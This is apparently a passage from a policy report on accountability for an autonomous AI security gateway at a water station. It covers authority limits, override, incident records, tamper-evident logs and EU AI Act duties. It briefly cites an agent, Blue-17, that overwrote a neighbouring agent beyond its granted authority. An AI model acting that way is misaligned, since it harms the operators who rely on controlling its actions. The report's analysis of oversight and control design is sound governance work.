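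Here *t* is how long the device has been acting alone, externality is the effect on other organisations, and the other letters are limits that the operator sets. If the device crosses any limit, it must ask for authorisation or reduce its authority. With *T* at 30 minutes, the rule would have ended the isolation at half past two, but only if the clock for *t* didn't depend on the broken timer. The utility could put that clock in the pump controller, so that one faulty update can't disable both the clock and the timer.

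The thresholds also need more work. The paper lists deploying deception both among the actions an operator might permit without approval and among the reasons to escalate. An operator who copies both lists would have to decide which one applies.

### Finding out who failed

Kang and colleagues propose a record for each party with four entries: its role, its authority, its duty and the evidence it must keep. After an incident, investigators go through the record to find which safeguard failed and who was in a position to prevent or detect the failure. For the isolated pump, it might look like this:

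| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, including the supervisor | Suspend the gateway's authority or halt it | Keep the envelope current, rehearse override and rollback | Envelope versions, maintenance record, alarm acknowledgements |
| Maker | Issue urgent updates, withdraw faulty responses | Test the gateway within its envelope, disclose known limits | Software versions, test reports |
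| Monitoring company | Hold actions that await approval, report incidents | Respond within the agreed time, preserve records | When the alert arrived and when someone opened it |

They also set seven conditions for due care. A deployment qualifies only if it meets all of them:

1. The organisation has a versioned envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a time limit.
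3. Independent evaluators have tested the device inside that envelope, with staged attacks and in shadow mode.
4. The logs reveal any tampering.
5. Safety-critical updates go in by the vendor's deadline.
6. People can override the device through several channels, and rehearse override and rollback on a published schedule.
7. The organisation reports incidents to the responsible registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

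In the pump case, the utility could have met all seven conditions and still emptied the tank. It may even have installed the faulty update promptly to meet the fifth. The conditions would work better if the fifth also required a short test of each update, at least of the timers.

A formula then estimates how much of the accountability falls on the organisation that deployed the device:

L = α × [outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P) + γ × [due care failed]

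Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't, *P* is the probability of an override in time, and α, β and γ are weights that policymakers choose. This example sets all three weights to 1. If investigators treat the unrecorded update as Kang and colleagues treat the unrecorded data migration, the update puts the isolation outside the envelope. Nobody could reach the gateway at two in the morning, so *P* is 0 and *L* is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. With the link up and *P* at 81%, *L* would be 1.19 for the same action.

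Under the formula, a remote station scores worst during an outage, even though outages are the main reason it needs a device that can act alone. An organisation can also lower its score by declaring a very wide envelope, because then almost nothing the device does falls outside it. An independent evaluator who refuses to approve an untested envelope would limit this, but the formula doesn't penalise width itself. It also leaves out the maker's share, which investigators have to work out from the evidence.

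Kang and colleagues say that *L* organises the review of evidence but doesn't calculate damages, and that the seven conditions give no automatic legal immunity. The Balsillie principles aren't law either. A court would decide the pump case under contracts and national liability rules, though good records would help the utility show that it took reasonable care.

### Whether deciding in advance is enough

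Both proposals hold people accountable for the limits they set beforehand. For fixed rules, this convincingly answers the objection that nobody decided what the device did. If an engineer signs a rule that isolates a controller whenever two detectors agree and the tank is full, the engineer has decided to isolate it in every such case, including the mistaken ones.

It becomes harder for the engineer to answer for the device's actions as the device gets more choice. With five assets and six responses, the gateway has 30 possible single actions, and one person can read and judge them all. If it can plan sequences of three actions, there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 possible sequences, and approving each action separately doesn't mean that anyone has considered the combinations. Isolating either pump alone may be acceptable, but isolating both would leave the town without water. The engineer can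 still answer for a limit on the combined effect, such as "never stop both pumps", as long as something other than the planner enforces it.

A useful test is whether the person who signed the envelope could have foreseen from it that the device might take this action in these circumstances. The isolation at two in the morning passes. De Lucia and colleagues' Blue-17, which overwrote a neighbouring agent because of an invalid signature, probably fails. If so, the organisation granted authority that nobody understood, and whoever approved the deployment should answer for that decision.

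The person who signs also needs the power to refuse. If the utility's managers have already bought the gateway and promised savings on night staff, an engineer's signature is weak evidence that the engineer made the decision. The record should also name the manager who accepted the risk. Both need to sign again whenever an update or a retrained detector reopens the decision.

### The gateway under the EU AI Act

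The EU's AI Act covers AI systems, not ordinary firewall rules written entirely by people. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components.

Whether the gateway stays outside the high-risk category depends on what it is allowed to do. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, places an AI system that monitors an energy grid's network outside the category. That system only alerts staff and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. The page places an AI pressure sensor for drinking water in the category. None of the page's cybersecurity examples can isolate a pump.

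A gateway that refuses to drain the tank is preventing physical harm, so its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists preventing physical harm among the safety functions in the Commission's draft guidelines, along with supervising another system that performs a safety function. The utility could leave those refusals to fixed rules and restrict the AI to detecting attacks, but the high-risk rules may still apply if the AI can stop a pump. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A recital helps interpret the law but can't override an article, so a utility whose AI can stop pumps should plan for the high-risk rules.

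AI in regulated products such as lifts or pressure equipment can be classed as high-risk by a separate route if the product needs an outside assessment. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), this route may cover AI used for cybersecurity. An assessment doesn't count if it is required only because of radio interference that doesn't affect health or safety, so a mobile modem wouldn't by itself make the gateway high-risk.

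The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, or such products themselves | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers further units of the same type and model, so a utility might buy an exempt gateway in 2029. The utility should ask whether retraining the detector counts as a significant change, because a gateway that learns could lose the exemption after an update. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

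The oversight duties don't rule out a device that acts alone. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The oversight must suit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context. Only certain biometric systems need two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Approving the gateway's actions in advance could therefore be lawful if someone can intervene effectively. During an outage, that would require a stop switch at the station. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it can't override.

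The organisation using the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. A missing maintenance entry could plausibly breach that duty. If the utility has reason to think the gateway presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the gateway and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

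The utility can also take on the maker's duties by accident. Suppose it buys a detector that only raises alerts and connects it to the pump controllers. If this changes the detector's purpose and makes it high-risk, the utility becomes its provider under the Act. The original maker must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system. A buyer should check for that exclusion before signing.

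### Duties of makers and internet providers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers the security of products with digital elements, whether or not they contain AI. It puts firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems in the stricter of its two classes of "important" products, a class that generally requires an outside assessment. Makers must also handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Under the Act as adopted, they must report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. That duty starts on 11 September 2026, and most others start on 11 December 2027.

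These duties should reduce the number of unsupported firewalls in use, but they may not cover the broken timer, because a timer that fails to end an isolation is a dangerous fault but not necessarily a security vulnerability. The purchase contract should therefore specify who pays if a temporary action doesn't end. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The AI Act's other duties, such as human oversight, still apply.

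Internet providers have less freedom to block traffic than the utility does. The EU's open-internet rules, Regulation (EU) 2015/2120, generally prohibit them from blocking or slowing particular traffic. One exception allows it, but only while this is necessary to protect the network, services on it or customers' equipment. A quarantine like the one Çetin and colleagues studied could qualify, because the infected devices were attacking other networks. Keeping a household in quarantine after it has removed the infection would be much harder to justify.

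The rules apply to companies that sell internet access to the public, so they don't limit what the utility's gateway may block at its own boundary. They do apply to the mobile operator that connects the station. If malware on the gateway floods other networks, the operator may cut the station off, so the utility should tell the operator in advance whom to phone.

Outside the EU's rules, official advice on AI in industrial systems is mostly voluntary. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe measures in place. The NCSC's 2026 interim advice on agents likewise begins with how much autonomy and risk the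 organisation will accept. Following either would have led the utility to ask what happens if the gateway doesn't reconnect a pump, but neither settles who pays for that failure.

### The record of each decision

None of these questions can be answered fairly without a record of what the gateway did and why. Yazdinejad and colleagues want each record to link the event, the input, the assessment and the action, and to identify the versions of the model and the policy. Kang and colleagues add the alternatives that the device considered and any override. For the isolated pump, the record might contain:

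| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and time | Unfamiliar program on pump controller 1, 02:00 |
| Inputs, with their age | Tank full, reading 3 minutes old; second pump running; no maintenance recorded |
| Assessment | Both detectors agree; estimated probability of attack 91% |
| Rule and versions | Outage rule for pump isolation; versions of the envelope, software and detectors |
| Alternatives | Refuse changes to the controller's settings; raise an alert only |
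| Action and planned end | Isolate controller 1 until 02:30 |
| Human involvement | Approval request sent, no reply; name of the person who signed the rule |
| Outcome | Reconnection failed; time and author of any override |

The record of a refused command should also include the sender's verified identity, the command, the predicted result and the limit the command would have broken. For a held transfer, the gateway should record the size, destination and sending machine, but not copy the data itself, which may be confidential.

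Under Kang and colleagues' 95% standard for evidence, a record can pass with one of 20 required items missing, and in this case that item could be the maintenance status. The utility should name a few items that a record must include to pass, whatever its percentage.

An attacker who controls the gateway will want to rewrite its records. As one defence, each record can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old record breaks the chain of fingerprints after it. The attacker could recalculate the whole chain, so the gateway should also send the latest fingerprint to the control centre every hour. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints add up to 768 bytes a day. None get through during an eight-hour outage, so the station also needs separate storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

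If each of the gateway's 100,000 daily events takes 1 KB, a full log grows by 100 MB a day. That is five times the station's daily limit for outgoing data, so the full log has to stay at the station, where six months of it take about 18 GB. The gateway can send out its records of actual blocks, because 50 a day at 10 KB each take only 0.5 MB a day.

Article 26 requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The utility should keep records of its rare, serious actions for longer, because six months of records would not be enough to compare one annual service day with the last. Routine logs contain the names and working hours of operators and contractors, which is a good reason to delete them on time.

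Access to the device's records should depend on the reader's role. Operators need an immediate, plain summary of what the device did and how to reverse it. The person who investigates an incident needs the full record and shouldn't be the person who signed the rule. The maker needs the technical entries but rarely the names. The monitoring company needs the entries that cover its contractual responsibilities. Regulators should get what the law entitles them to, in a form they can check without the maker's help.

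The person whose command or connection the gateway stopped should also learn that it happened, roughly why, and whom to call. As with refused commands, only verified senders should get the details, while unknown senders get just a contact address. The gateway should log each time someone opens a full record, and nobody, including the utility's administrators, should be able to edit that record.
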